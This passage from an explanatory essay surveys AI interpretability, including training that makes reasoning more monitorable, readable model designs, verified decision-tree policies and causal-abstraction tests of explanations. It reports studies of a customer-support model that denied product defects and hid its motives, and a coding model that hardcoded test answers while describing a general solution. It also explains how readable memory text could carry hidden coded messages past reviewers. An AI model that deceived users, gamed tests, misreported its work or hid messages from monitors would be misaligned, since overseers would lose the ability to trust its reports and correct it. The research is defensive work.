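Suppose one attempt at the scoring task leads to a script that skips blanks and another leads to a script that counts them as wrong. If the skipping script has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other attempt's reasoning, the average is 0.5 and the term in brackets is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If the reasoning in both attempts is "I'll write a script to compute accuracy", the skipping script is equally likely after either one, so the reward is zero. In effect, the method penalises the vague label "Scored both models".

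The training has two refinements. It concentrates on the least informative three-quarters of the texts, so that the model can't raise its average by improving texts that are already good. It also limits how far the model can change which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without this limit, the model could earn the reward by inventing a code in which "accuracy" means one script and "precision" another.

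The researchers first damaged several models' reasoning and then tried to repair it. For example, they trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly, which lowered its combined score for legibility and coverage from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings.

The results were more striking for a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects and to leave its motives out of its written reasoning. The new training cut its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations. The share of deceptive replies that a monitor could recognise from the reasoning rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

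A coding model that cheated on its tests improved less. A monitor reading its reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before the training and 37.4% after, so most of it still went unnoticed. Longer texts don't explain the gain, because the monitor caught only 3.9% when the researchers rewarded length alone. The researchers also checked whether the models were just copying their answers into the reasoning, and removing the copies made little difference.

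The most relevant result for a reviewer is that the training made the coding model's reasoning sounder. Before the training, the model often described a general solution in its reasoning and then wrote a program that contained only the answers to the known tests. Afterwards, the reasoning more often described the program it actually wrote. Cutting the reasoning short also affected the outcome more than before, in both the coding and customer-support models. This effect did not grow on safety benchmarks, although monitors still became better at predicting whether a reply would be safe.

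These models are fairly small by current standards, and the tasks are short. Scoring every output against every alternative piece of reasoning would require a lot of compute for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, and Anwar and colleagues don't know whether the gains would last through further training. The group's earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, shows that monitoring can work only if the reasoning carries some information about the output, but that this isn't enough, because the monitor may fail to extract the information or may misjudge what it means.

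The reward also favours text that predicts what the model will do, even if it doesn't explain why. "I'll skip the blanks" would get the same reward with or without an honest reason attached, if both versions made the script equally likely. A user comparing two models could spot the scoring rule from either version, but a developer trying to find out why the agent keeps choosing that rule would need the reason, and might have to look for it in the activations or build an agent that makes its decisions through readable steps.

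## Building agents whose readable steps do the work

A developer can also build an agent that reaches its result by carrying out the same steps a person reads, so changing a step changes the result. Every design of this kind still has opaque parts. How much it helps a reviewer depends on what it requires the agent to show and what can still happen hidden inside a single step.

### Models small enough to read

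The simplest approach is to use a model that a person can read in full. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for this in areas such as bail and parole. She points out that a separate explanation must disagree with the original model somewhere, because if it never did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader doesn't know which cases.

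An explanation can also match a model's predictions but get the model's reasons wrong. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so the simple model could have used race as a stand-in for them.

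Rudin would replace COMPAS with three if-then rules, which an algorithm called CORELS found in the data. The rules use only age and the number of past crimes, and they predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Long forms also lead to more data-entry errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

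She calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. When her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms they compared differed in performance by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms would have. This is good evidence about tables but not about agents, which work mostly with text. The Lisbon agent could rank flights with a three-line rule, but it would still need a language model to get the dates and prices from the airlines' pages.

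Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, reply that transparency is necessary for comprehension but does not guarantee it. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about the input. It may have thousands of branches, too many for a person to take in, even though each one is easy to follow. A short formula doesn't help if its inputs are unintelligible numbers from another model. Even small trees can mislead. In a study Sokol and Vogt cite, people tended to pick the question at the top of a tree as the most important one, though it may not be.

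Someone still has to reason about a transparent model, but Sokol and Vogt allow a program to do part of this work. For a large decision tree, the program could show only the branch that led to a decision, or a small change in the input that would lead to a different decision. This explanation is produced after the fact and leaves out most of the tree, but it is sound because it comes from the model itself, not an imitation of it.

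### Language models with readable parts

Other researchers are trying to make part of a language model readable. A 2026 survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, sorts these attempts by five design principles, including keeping most of the network inactive and tying its internal values to named concepts.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. To find the part of a model that performs a task, they froze as many components as they could at their average values while the model could still do the task. The part that remained was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent part of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

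One of these circuits closes strings. A Python string can open with a single or double quotation mark and has to close with the same kind. One neuron responds to both marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The published diagram shows the whole circuit, which has 12 nodes and nine connections.

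A complete description like this lets people predict a model's behavior. Another circuit averaged a signal over all the preceding text to measure how deeply a list was nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly. The model did make this error, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models will probably never match the leading ones. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A researcher needed about a day to interpret each of three circuits, which were chosen because they seemed simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in sparse models can be explained on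 their own, unlike those in ordinary models.

Steerling-8B makes less of the model readable but is far more capable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company Guide Labs built it. They placed a layer of concepts just before the final layer, which scores the possible output tokens. The final layer receives

h = k + u + ε,

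where k is a weighted sum of named concepts, u is a weighted sum of unnamed concepts that the model developed in training, and ε is whatever is left over. The final layer only multiplies h by a set of weights W_y for each token y, so the token's score splits exactly into three parts:

ℓ_y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y.

Suppose "Friday" gets a score of 10, of which 6 comes from named concepts, 3 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder. A reviewer can divide the 6 among the individual named concepts. If one concept contributed 2, removing it from the layer would lower the score by exactly 2.

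The model has 33,732 named concepts. On average, the concept layer accounts for 87.6% of the size of the scores, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. In the example, the equivalent figure would be 90%, although named concepts contribute only 60% of the score.

The rest of the network, which determines which concepts apply, is still opaque. The list of concepts behind "Friday" might include calendar dates and air travel, but that would not explain why the agent chose Friday over Saturday. A concept's name can also be incomplete. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. A language model rated how well the tokens that each concept promotes fit its name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

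Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That gap reflects both the concept layer and the smaller amount of training, so it doesn't measure the effect of either alone. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the layer, and concluded that it lowers performance only slightly and that this loss does not grow with scale.

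### Decision trees that a program can verify

Some researchers choose readable models mainly so that a program can prove things about them. In control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, the rule that picks an action in each situation is called a *policy*. Neural networks learn good policies, but proving anything about them is slow or infeasible. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a decision tree to imitate the network. Their method, VIPER, works like this:

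1. Run the network and record the situations it meets and the actions it takes.
2. Train a tree to choose the same actions.
3. Run the tree and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the data, train a new tree, and repeat. Keep the best tree.

The third step matters because an imperfect tree gets into situations that the network would have avoided. VIPER also favours situations in which a mistake is expensive. It samples each situation s in proportion to

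V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the reward the network can expect from there and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it takes action a first. With the pole upright, V might be 100 and the worst action might lower that to 98, for a weight of 2. With the pole about to fall, the worst action might leave only 5, for a weight of 95. This focus keeps the trees small. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes to play perfectly, while an earlier method needed 7,967.

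A decision tree divides all possible situations into regions with simple boundaries and gives a simple rule for acting in each. In a simplified version of Pong, this structure let Bastani and colleagues express "the paddle never misses the ball" as a set of linear inequalities and have a program search for exceptions. The program found that the paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The researchers added a node to the tree for this case, and the program then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

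The network that the tree imitated did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues had no way to tell whether it had others. The proof covers only the tree, so a company that verified a tree and then sold the network would have proved nothing about its product. A company might be tempted to do this because the network can perform slightly better. On a task with a simulated running robot, the network scored 4,189 and the tree 4,014, about 4% less.

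That tree had 9,757 nodes. A program can verify some trees that are too big for anyone to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always trace the rules behind an action in a deep VIPER tree but could not do the tree's computation themselves.

The reader also has to check exactly what has been proved. Bastani and colleagues used a simplified version of the physics to prove that their cart-pole tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) examined longer runs in *VESPA*. Their program starts with a box containing every permitted starting state, cuts it wherever the tree changes its action, and calculates where each piece will be one step later. It repeats this until a piece leaves the safe region or the time limit is reached. The calculated pieces are slightly too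 large, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm.

König and colleagues applied this to six high-scoring cart-pole policies, three of them from VIPER. All six passed for ten steps, but none could be proved safe for 200, and one was verified for only 27. One of the VIPER trees failed from 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a thousand ordinary tests would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of revealing the fault.

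VESPA then trains on the failures by starting half of the practice runs from states that led to them. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. König and colleagues think the score probably fell because the practice runs stopped at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps. In a task where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a policy that the program proved would always reach the goal in time, and the scores rose slightly.

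These proofs require an exact model of how the world responds to each action, which exists for a cart and pole but not for an airline's website. For an agent, the more realistic use is probably what König and colleagues call shielding, in which a separate component blocks or overrides unsafe actions. A short program could block payment unless the date, airports and price on the checkout page match the traveller's request. The traveller could read and test that program even if the agent's search remained opaque. The program would stop a booking for the wrong day, but it couldn't detect that the agent had missed a cheaper flight.

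### Sub-questions answered in isolation

A small decision tree can't reproduce a language model, but a developer can divide the model's task into parts that a person can understand separately. Supporters call this *factored cognition*. In *The spectrum* (2022), the research organisation Ought argues for building AI systems this way and judging them by their process, not their outcomes. For example, someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them could ask whether each study is relevant to them, whether it was a randomised trial, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. A person can check each answer without knowing whether the supplements work.

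Ought gives two reasons for judging the process rather than the outcome. For tasks such as long-range forecasting or policy, nobody can wait decades to see whether the advice was good. Also, a system that learns from measured outcomes may find ways to make the measurements look good without doing what people wanted.

Dividing a system into parts with sensible names is not enough to make it understandable. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at expert level. One of its parts looks like a model of how the game develops, but training adjusted all the parts together to win games, so that part need not represent anything a person would recognise. Each part has to be trained for its own job, and Ought admits that developers will be under pressure to give this up because training the whole system together almost always improves the score they care about.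 Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems and abandoned them for this reason. A critic could add that people have limited time for supervision and might do better to spend it describing the outcome they want.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured the benefits and drawbacks of decomposition in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. In their factored method, a language model breaks a question into sub-questions. Fresh copies of the model answer these one at a time, without seeing the original question. The original model may then use these answers to write more sub-questions. Finally, it receives the original question with the sub-questions and their answers, and chooses a final answer.

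The researchers compared this with ordinary written reasoning and with a middle option, in which the model writes sub-questions and answers in one continuous text. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and two of the tests from the last section, planting a mistake and suggesting a wrong answer.

| | Ordinary reasoning | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
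| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

When the sub-questions were isolated, the final answer depended much more on the written steps. The user's suggestion also did less than half as much damage, because the copies of the model answering the sub-questions never saw it. Isolation matters more here than format, since the middle option, writing the sub-questions in one text, made the model more vulnerable to the suggestion.

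Isolation lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. The same model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples but did no reasoning, so isolation lost about two-thirds of the benefit of reasoning. The test used one model from 2023 with no special training in decomposition, and current models might lose less.

Isolation also has limits. The model sees the user's suggestion when it writes the sub-questions and again when it chooses the final answer, and it can ignore sub-answers that conflict with its choice. Some sub-questions made no sense without their context, and some sets of answers supported more than one option. Each sub-answer also comes from an opaque model.

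The size of the sub-questions therefore matters a lot. If the agent that compared two models on 400 questions asks, "What fraction of all 400 questions did model B get right?", readers can see the scoring rule. But if it asks, "How accurate is model B?", the copy that answers has to decide how to treat the 100 blanks, and readers can't see that decision in the step.

### A memory written in English

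The online post *AI Transparency* proposes making an agent's memory readable. In its opening thought experiment, you can read another person's thoughts faster than they can think them, and can disable that person by pressing a button. They could not harm you on purpose, because you would see the plan forming and stop them. The post argues that this would work even if they were much cleverer than you, because people have to build a complicated plan over many thoughts.

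The proposed AI system would have a few *thought registers*, small stores of English text. At each step, the model would read the registers and write new text into them. Only the text in the registers would carry over to the next step. A person would read the registers and approve the next step or stop the system.

Each register would hold a few kilobits. Four kilobits is 500 characters at eight bits each, or about 80 words. This limit is much stricter than in ordinary written reasoning, where a model can look back over thousands of words and over what it computed while reading them. If an agent with registers left "skip the blanks" out of its notes, it could not remember the rule at the next step. It could still make the same choice again from scratch, or carry it out within one step.

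The argument depends on two assumptions. One is that a complex plan can't fit inside a single step. That may be true of people, but the registers limit only what passes between steps, not how much the model computes within one. As earlier sections described, Claude 3.5 Haiku planned rhymes before it began a line of verse, and GPT-6 Astra can solve hard maths problems without writing down any steps. Planning to mislead a reviewer could well be easier. The post suggests training the model to plan over several steps, but a model that usually does so may still be able to plan in one. A much smaller network would set a firmer limit, but it would also make the agent less capable.

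The other assumption is that the words keep their ordinary meanings. According to the post, the text could turn into gibberish or acquire a second, hidden meaning, but suitable training should prevent both. A commenter asked whether the model might learn an arbitrary mapping between meanings and sentences. Training can reward text that reads like normal English, but that doesn't ensure the model uses the text to mean what a reader would take it to mean. If a register contains ten phrases, each with 16 equally innocent wordings, the choice of wordings could carry 40 hidden bits, enough to distinguish about a trillion messages.

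A second model could reword the registers between steps to destroy any code that depends on exact wording, but a code based on which true facts the first model included would survive.

The post concludes that deception would no longer be possible, but this follows only if both assumptions hold. The weaker claim, that registers would make long and elaborate deception harder, is plausible. The author thinks a good team could build such a system within a year and that it would probably perform somewhat worse than an ordinary one, but offers no measurements. Approval would also be slow, since someone who takes 20 seconds to read each 80-word step would need more than five hours to approve 1,000 steps.

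### Judgement that resists being written down

All these designs assume that good decisions can be broken into steps that people understand, but some probably can't. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, combined a search through possible moves with a neural network that estimated how promising each position was. The search is easy to read because it consists of sequences of moves. The network's estimate is a single score that reflects an enormous number of earlier games, and nobody can say how any one of them contributed.

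AlphaGo's designers could have it display a few lines of play that happened to agree with its network's score for a position. A spectator might find them convincing but would learn almost nothing about why the network gave that score. The designers could make more of the decision readable by moving computing time from the network to the search, but the program would play worse. Similarly, an experienced manager who is told to justify a hunch may invent a weak argument for it, then drop the hunch when a colleague refutes the argument, even if the hunch was sound.

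The measured penalties for readability are consistent with this. Rudin found almost no penalty for readable rules when people had already turned the data into meaningful columns. The penalty is large for sparse networks because they have to learn everything from raw text. Requiring readable steps carries the smallest penalty where people already understand the task, and they probably need less help from AI there.

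An agent can still be open about a judgement it can't explain. Suppose it rejects a cheap plane ticket because the seller looks fraudulent. It could record that it can't explain this judgement and that 94 of the last 100 such judgements proved correct, rather than invent reasons. A reviewer could then check the track record, though not the reasoning, and decide whether a 6% error rate is acceptable for buying a plane ticket.

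## Measuring whether a simplified account is faithful

Most accounts are presented as descriptions of how a system reached its decision, so a reviewer needs to know how far to believe them. The simplest check is to compare the account's predictions with what the system does. Stronger tests change something inside the system and check whether the account still predicts the result. The strongest tests prove a guarantee about the system, but so far they work only on very small models.

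### Agreement with the original

Suppose g is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a system f. Its fidelity on n inputs is the share on which the two agree:

F = (number of inputs x for which g(x) = f(x)) / n.

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes global explanations, which describe how an algorithm works as a whole, from local ones, which describe a particular decision. If the n inputs are a fair sample of everything the system handles, F is a global measure.

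Suppose an agent tidying a company's files decides whether to keep or delete each of 1,000 files, and deletes 16. A surrogate made of a few rules matches 980 of these decisions, so its fidelity is 98%. But it matches only one of the 16 deletions, so its fidelity is 6% on the decisions someone might regret. A surrogate that always answered "keep" would have a higher overall fidelity, 98.4%.

Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for agreement by chance, exposes the problem. The surrogate's 20 mistakes are 15 missed deletions and five files that it wrongly expected the agent to delete, so it predicts six deletions in all. Two people who deleted files at random at these rates, 16 and six in 1,000, would agree 97.82% of the time. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the surrogate achieves:

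κ = (0.9800 − 0.9782) / (1 − 0.9782) ≈ 0.08.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Reporting fidelity separately for deletions is even clearer, but the reviewer has to know in advance that deletions are the decisions to check.

Local fidelity asks only for agreement near one case. LIME, the method that gave the doctor a short list of flu symptoms, makes many slightly altered copies z of the case and looks for a simple g that makes

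Σ w(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²

small, where the weight w(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The result depends on which copies the program makes. Suppose the agent deletes any file older than 90 days, and also deletes large files when the disk is nearly full. If the disk is half empty and the copies vary only the file's age and size, a local surrogate may report that age is all that matters. This is correct for every copy and will be wrong when the disk fills up.

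A simplified account can match all of a system's outputs and still be wrong about how the system produced them. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 measures of fidelity to see which could tell valid explanations from broken ones. The tests used ten simulated systems, including a gas, a logic circuit and the MOS 6502 (an early microprocessor), each with an accepted high-level explanation. They also used broken versions in which the explanation no longer fitted the system.

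Only measures that intervened on the system reliably showed whether a simplified account was faithful, and even some of those missed certain faults. Measures that compared only outputs were unreliable, as were measures of how sensitive the outputs were to each input or of what information the internal states contained.

### What an account says and what it omits

A stepwise account of an agent's run describes what happened on one occasion and may predict nothing, so it is not a surrogate. A reviewer can still ask whether it is sound and complete. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) used these terms in *Too much, too little, or just right?* to study what explanations programs should give ordinary users. Their results suggested that completeness did more than soundness to help people correctly understand how the program worked.

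As simple fractions, the two measures are

soundness = (true statements in the account) / (all statements in the account)

completeness = (important facts in the account) / (all important facts in the run).

If all four statements in an account are true and they cover three of the five facts the reader needs, the account's soundness is 100% and its completeness is 60%.

The two fractions are not equally easy to calculate. A reader can count the statements in an account and, if each one points to an event in the log, look them up. Six statements about a run of 2,000 events take six lookups. But counting the important facts in the run requires going through all 2,000 events, and a reader who has only the account can't tell where to start.

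Some statements are as hard to check as omissions because they depend on what is absent from the record. One event can support "opened the airline's website", but no single event can establish "compared all direct flights" or "sent no personal data to third parties". Nor can a single event establish that an account leaves out nothing important.

Sampling helps only if the omissions are common. If 60 of the 2,000 events are important and missing from the account, a reviewer who reads 100 events at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the only important omission is a single command that deleted a folder, the chance is 5%. A program can search the whole log for deletions or payments in seconds, so a reviewer can often establish that an account includes every event of the kinds they already know to look for. This kind of search would probably have missed the choice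 to skip blank answers, because no one would have thought to look for it.

### Changing the system and checking the prediction

An account of a mechanism should let a reader predict what happens when somebody interferes with that mechanism. For example, the agent that compared two models on 400 questions reported scores of 75% and 80%. Its script may have skipped blank answers or counted them as wrong, and a reader can't tell which from the scores alone. A developer could find out by replacing every blank with a wrong answer and running the script again. The scores will stay the same if the script counted blanks as wrong, but if it skipped them, the scores will fall to 71% and 60%, putting the other model ahead.

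The theory of causal abstraction applies this idea to the inside of a neural network. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave it an influential definition in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it into a method for testing explanations of language models. The theory treats the network as a low-level causal model, L, and the explanation as a high-level causal model, H. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each from the others.

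A map τ translates states of the network into states of the explanation, and a second map ω translates each change i that someone might make to the network into the matching change to the explanation. In the version that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out, H is an exact abstraction of L if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every change i that ω covers. The left side means changing the network, running it and translating the result. The right side means translating the change first and then running the explanation. Both routes must lead to the same place.

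Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone claims that it first computes S = a + b, holds S in a certain group of neurons, and then adds c. A tester can run the network on 2, 3 and 4, which gives 9, and on 10, 20 and 30, which gives 60. The tester then repeats the first run but replaces the values of those neurons with their values from the second. If the explanation is right, S is now 30 instead of 5, so the output should be 30 + 4 = 34. If the neurons held b + c, the output would be 2 + 50 = 52, and if the network didn't use them, it would still be 9. Ordinary runs can't distinguish these three cases because the network could add correctly in all of them.

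Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. They repeat it with many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (swaps after which the output is what the explanation predicts) / (all swaps).

If 86 of 100 swaps give the predicted sum, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 86%. The score needs a baseline, because on a yes-or-no task even a worthless explanation will be right about half the time. Swapping "Texas" for "California" in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a less formal experiment of the same kind.

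*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under these changes is not enough to show where in the network each part of the explanation belongs. For that, researchers use a stricter version called constructive abstraction. It assigns each variable of the explanation its own group of neurons, with no overlaps, and puts the remaining neurons in a separate group.

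### What an average can hide

A single IIA score can hide a pattern, as the 98% fidelity of the file agent's surrogate did. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sorts inputs into groups within which nearly every swap works. Its first example is a small network trained to work out "(p and q) or r", where each of p, q and r is true half the time. One location in the network had an IIA of about 78%, which suggested that it might hold the final answer. The swaps worked well among inputs where "p and q" was false. For those inputs the answer is r, so a location that held only r would appear to hold the answer.

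In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues looked for the place where Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, represents the language spoken in a city. The best candidate had an IIA of only 14.3% overall, but around 98% for swaps among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities. Those high scores are weak evidence that the location represents language, because swapping two cities that share a language should leave the answer unchanged, so a location with no information about language could also score well. They conclude that the location separates a few large groups of cities and does not represent language in general.

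IIA has two other gaps. It compares only the final outputs, so an intermediate step can be wrong without affecting the score. It also takes for granted that the leftover neurons don't matter. In six experiments in which Méloux and colleagues broke an explanation in a subtle way, IIA detected the fault in only two. Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six:

CAE = E[ D( Run(H_ω(i)), τ(Run(L_i)) ) ].

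D is the difference between the explanation's prediction and the translated result, and E is the average over many random changes. Some of these changes add noise to the parts of the system that the explanation ignores. If the explanation is right to ignore them, the noise should make no difference, so these changes directly test whether the explanation is complete. Versions of the measure without the noise missed two of the six faults.

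For most of the systems, 30 random changes were enough to recognise a bad explanation almost every time, but rare errors take more tests to find. If an explanation is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, the number of tests needed is proportional to 1/p, however big the network is. The file agent's surrogate missed 15 deletions in 1,000 decisions, so a person would need to check about 200 random decisions for a 95% chance of seeing one of them. For an error on one input in 10,000, the same chance would require about 30,000.

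Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds the statistics that many of these experiments lack. He defines fidelity as

F = 1 − E[d],

where d is the disagreement between system and explanation on one test, from 0 to 1. The average depends on which inputs and changes the tester chooses. An explanation might hold up when each internal variable has a 10% chance of being swapped and fail when the chance is 50%, so a fidelity score means little unless the tester reports how they chose. To estimate F to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, a cautious formula asks for

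n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests. For 95% confidence, that is 738 tests for a margin of five percentage points and about 18,400 for a margin of one. By the same formula, 16 deletions give a margin of 34 points.

The formula is valid only if the tester fixes n in advance. In practice, people stop when the results look good, or start searching for more failures like the ones they have found. Asiaee provides wider margins that remain valid however often the tester checks the results. He corrects for the targeted searching by giving less weight to tests that the tester has deliberately made more common. With this correction, a reviewer of the file agent could draw half of their tests from the 16 deletions. Each deletion would then count for 0.032 of a test (0.016/0.5) and each other decision for 1.968, and the weighted disagreement would still average 2%.

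### Maps that fit any explanation

All these scores depend on the map from neurons to variables, which someone has to find. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs contain matching objects or neither does. The natural explanation has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches. Researchers could not find either variable in any fixed set of neurons, but they found both after rotating the space of activations, which means treating certain weighted combinations of neurons as the basic units. Some flexibility in the map is therefore necessary.

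The test is worthless if the map is too flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, including that the network's activations differ for every input. Roughly speaking, a powerful enough map can then recover the entire input from the activations and do the algorithm's calculation itself, so the explanation passes the test because of the map's calculation.

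Their experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. They trained flexible maps, themselves small neural networks, on language models that had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. With a flexible map, it reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It also fitted small trained models that could not do the task. Maps limited to rotations and similar linear operations came close to a perfect score only when the model had finished training and could do the task.

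One reply is to allow only linear maps. Later layers can easily read information stored linearly, so the network is more likely to be using it. Sutter and colleagues object that a linear test would miss information that some networks store in other ways. For example, small networks trained to repeat sequences encode a symbol's position in the size of the activations. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stored a causal variable non-linearly, but nobody has shown that it can't happen.

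Geiger and colleagues accept the proof but draw a different conclusion. They think a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, if even a complicated map can match the two, but that a *good* explanation must also predict what the system will do in new situations. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by checking each pair, the same method should work with arrows pointing up and down. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was wrong or too general. Sutter and colleagues also think generalisation should be central to these tests. Their flexible maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when the names were not in the training data.

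Generalisation is the more convincing answer, because it tests what a reviewer wants to know and doesn't require deciding which maps are natural. An untrained network is also a useful control. If an explanation fits a network with random weights as well as it fits the real one, the score is evidence only about the map.

The same caution applies to accounts of an agent's run. A language model that summarises logs can map the same log to many different accounts, so if someone asks it to show how a run followed the agent's plan, it can probably find a reading in which the run did. A reviewer could test for this by giving the model the same plan with the log of an unrelated run and checking whether its summary also shows that run following the plan.

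### Turning an explanation into a proof

High fidelity does not make an account simple. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, any circuit is a faithful interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure fidelity and simplicity together by using an explanation to prove a minimum for the model's accuracy:

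average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b.

The quality of the explanation depends on two numbers, the guaranteed accuracy b and the amount of computation needed to prove it. Running the model on every possible input gives the best possible b without any explanation, but it takes an enormous amount of computation. With no computation at all, the only guarantee is that the accuracy is at least zero. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high b with little computation.

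They tried this on 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP layers, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or nearly 17 million, few enough to check them all. The researchers worked out that the models pay more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and then copy the number they attend to most. They turned parts of this explanation into 102 proof strategies. Four of them show the trade-off:

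| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it checks every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the model into three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The fuller explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The fuller explanation, without a trick for adding up two terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

Knowing how the model divides into paths reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, because if the model is right on the relevant ones, it must be right on the rest. The fuller explanation reduces the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points.

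The guarantee falls because the proof must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. If the explanation ignores a small term in the model's calculation, the proof assumes that term always does as much damage as it can. The guarantee therefore depends directly on how faithful the explanation is. For example, one simplification treated attention as depending only on the size of the number. Among proofs of similar length that used this simplification, the guarantee was tighter for models that it described more accurately.

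The same assumption is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. When several parts of a calculation each have a small unexplained error, the proof must allow for the errors adding up in the worst possible way, though in practice they mostly cancel or stay small. For one set of matrices, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and some proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. They suggest future work may have to replace strict proofs with arguments about what typically happens.

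A low guarantee is also hard to interpret. The last two rows of the table use much the same understanding of the model, but a mathematical trick doubles the guarantee. A low guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody has found a clever enough proof.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a test for any explanation of a model's mechanism, however researchers arrived at it, and lists later studies that use them. In one of these, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined small networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of rearranging five objects. Two earlier papers had explained how such networks work, but the method showed that both explanations were incomplete, because neither was enough to prove a useful guarantee of accuracy. Using a more detailed explanation, Wu and colleagues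 proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate.

No one can yet write such a proof for an agent. It would need a precise definition of a correct answer and of the inputs the system will face. A correct answer to "Book the cheapest direct flight" is hard to define that precisely, and the agent's inputs include whatever is on the web that day.

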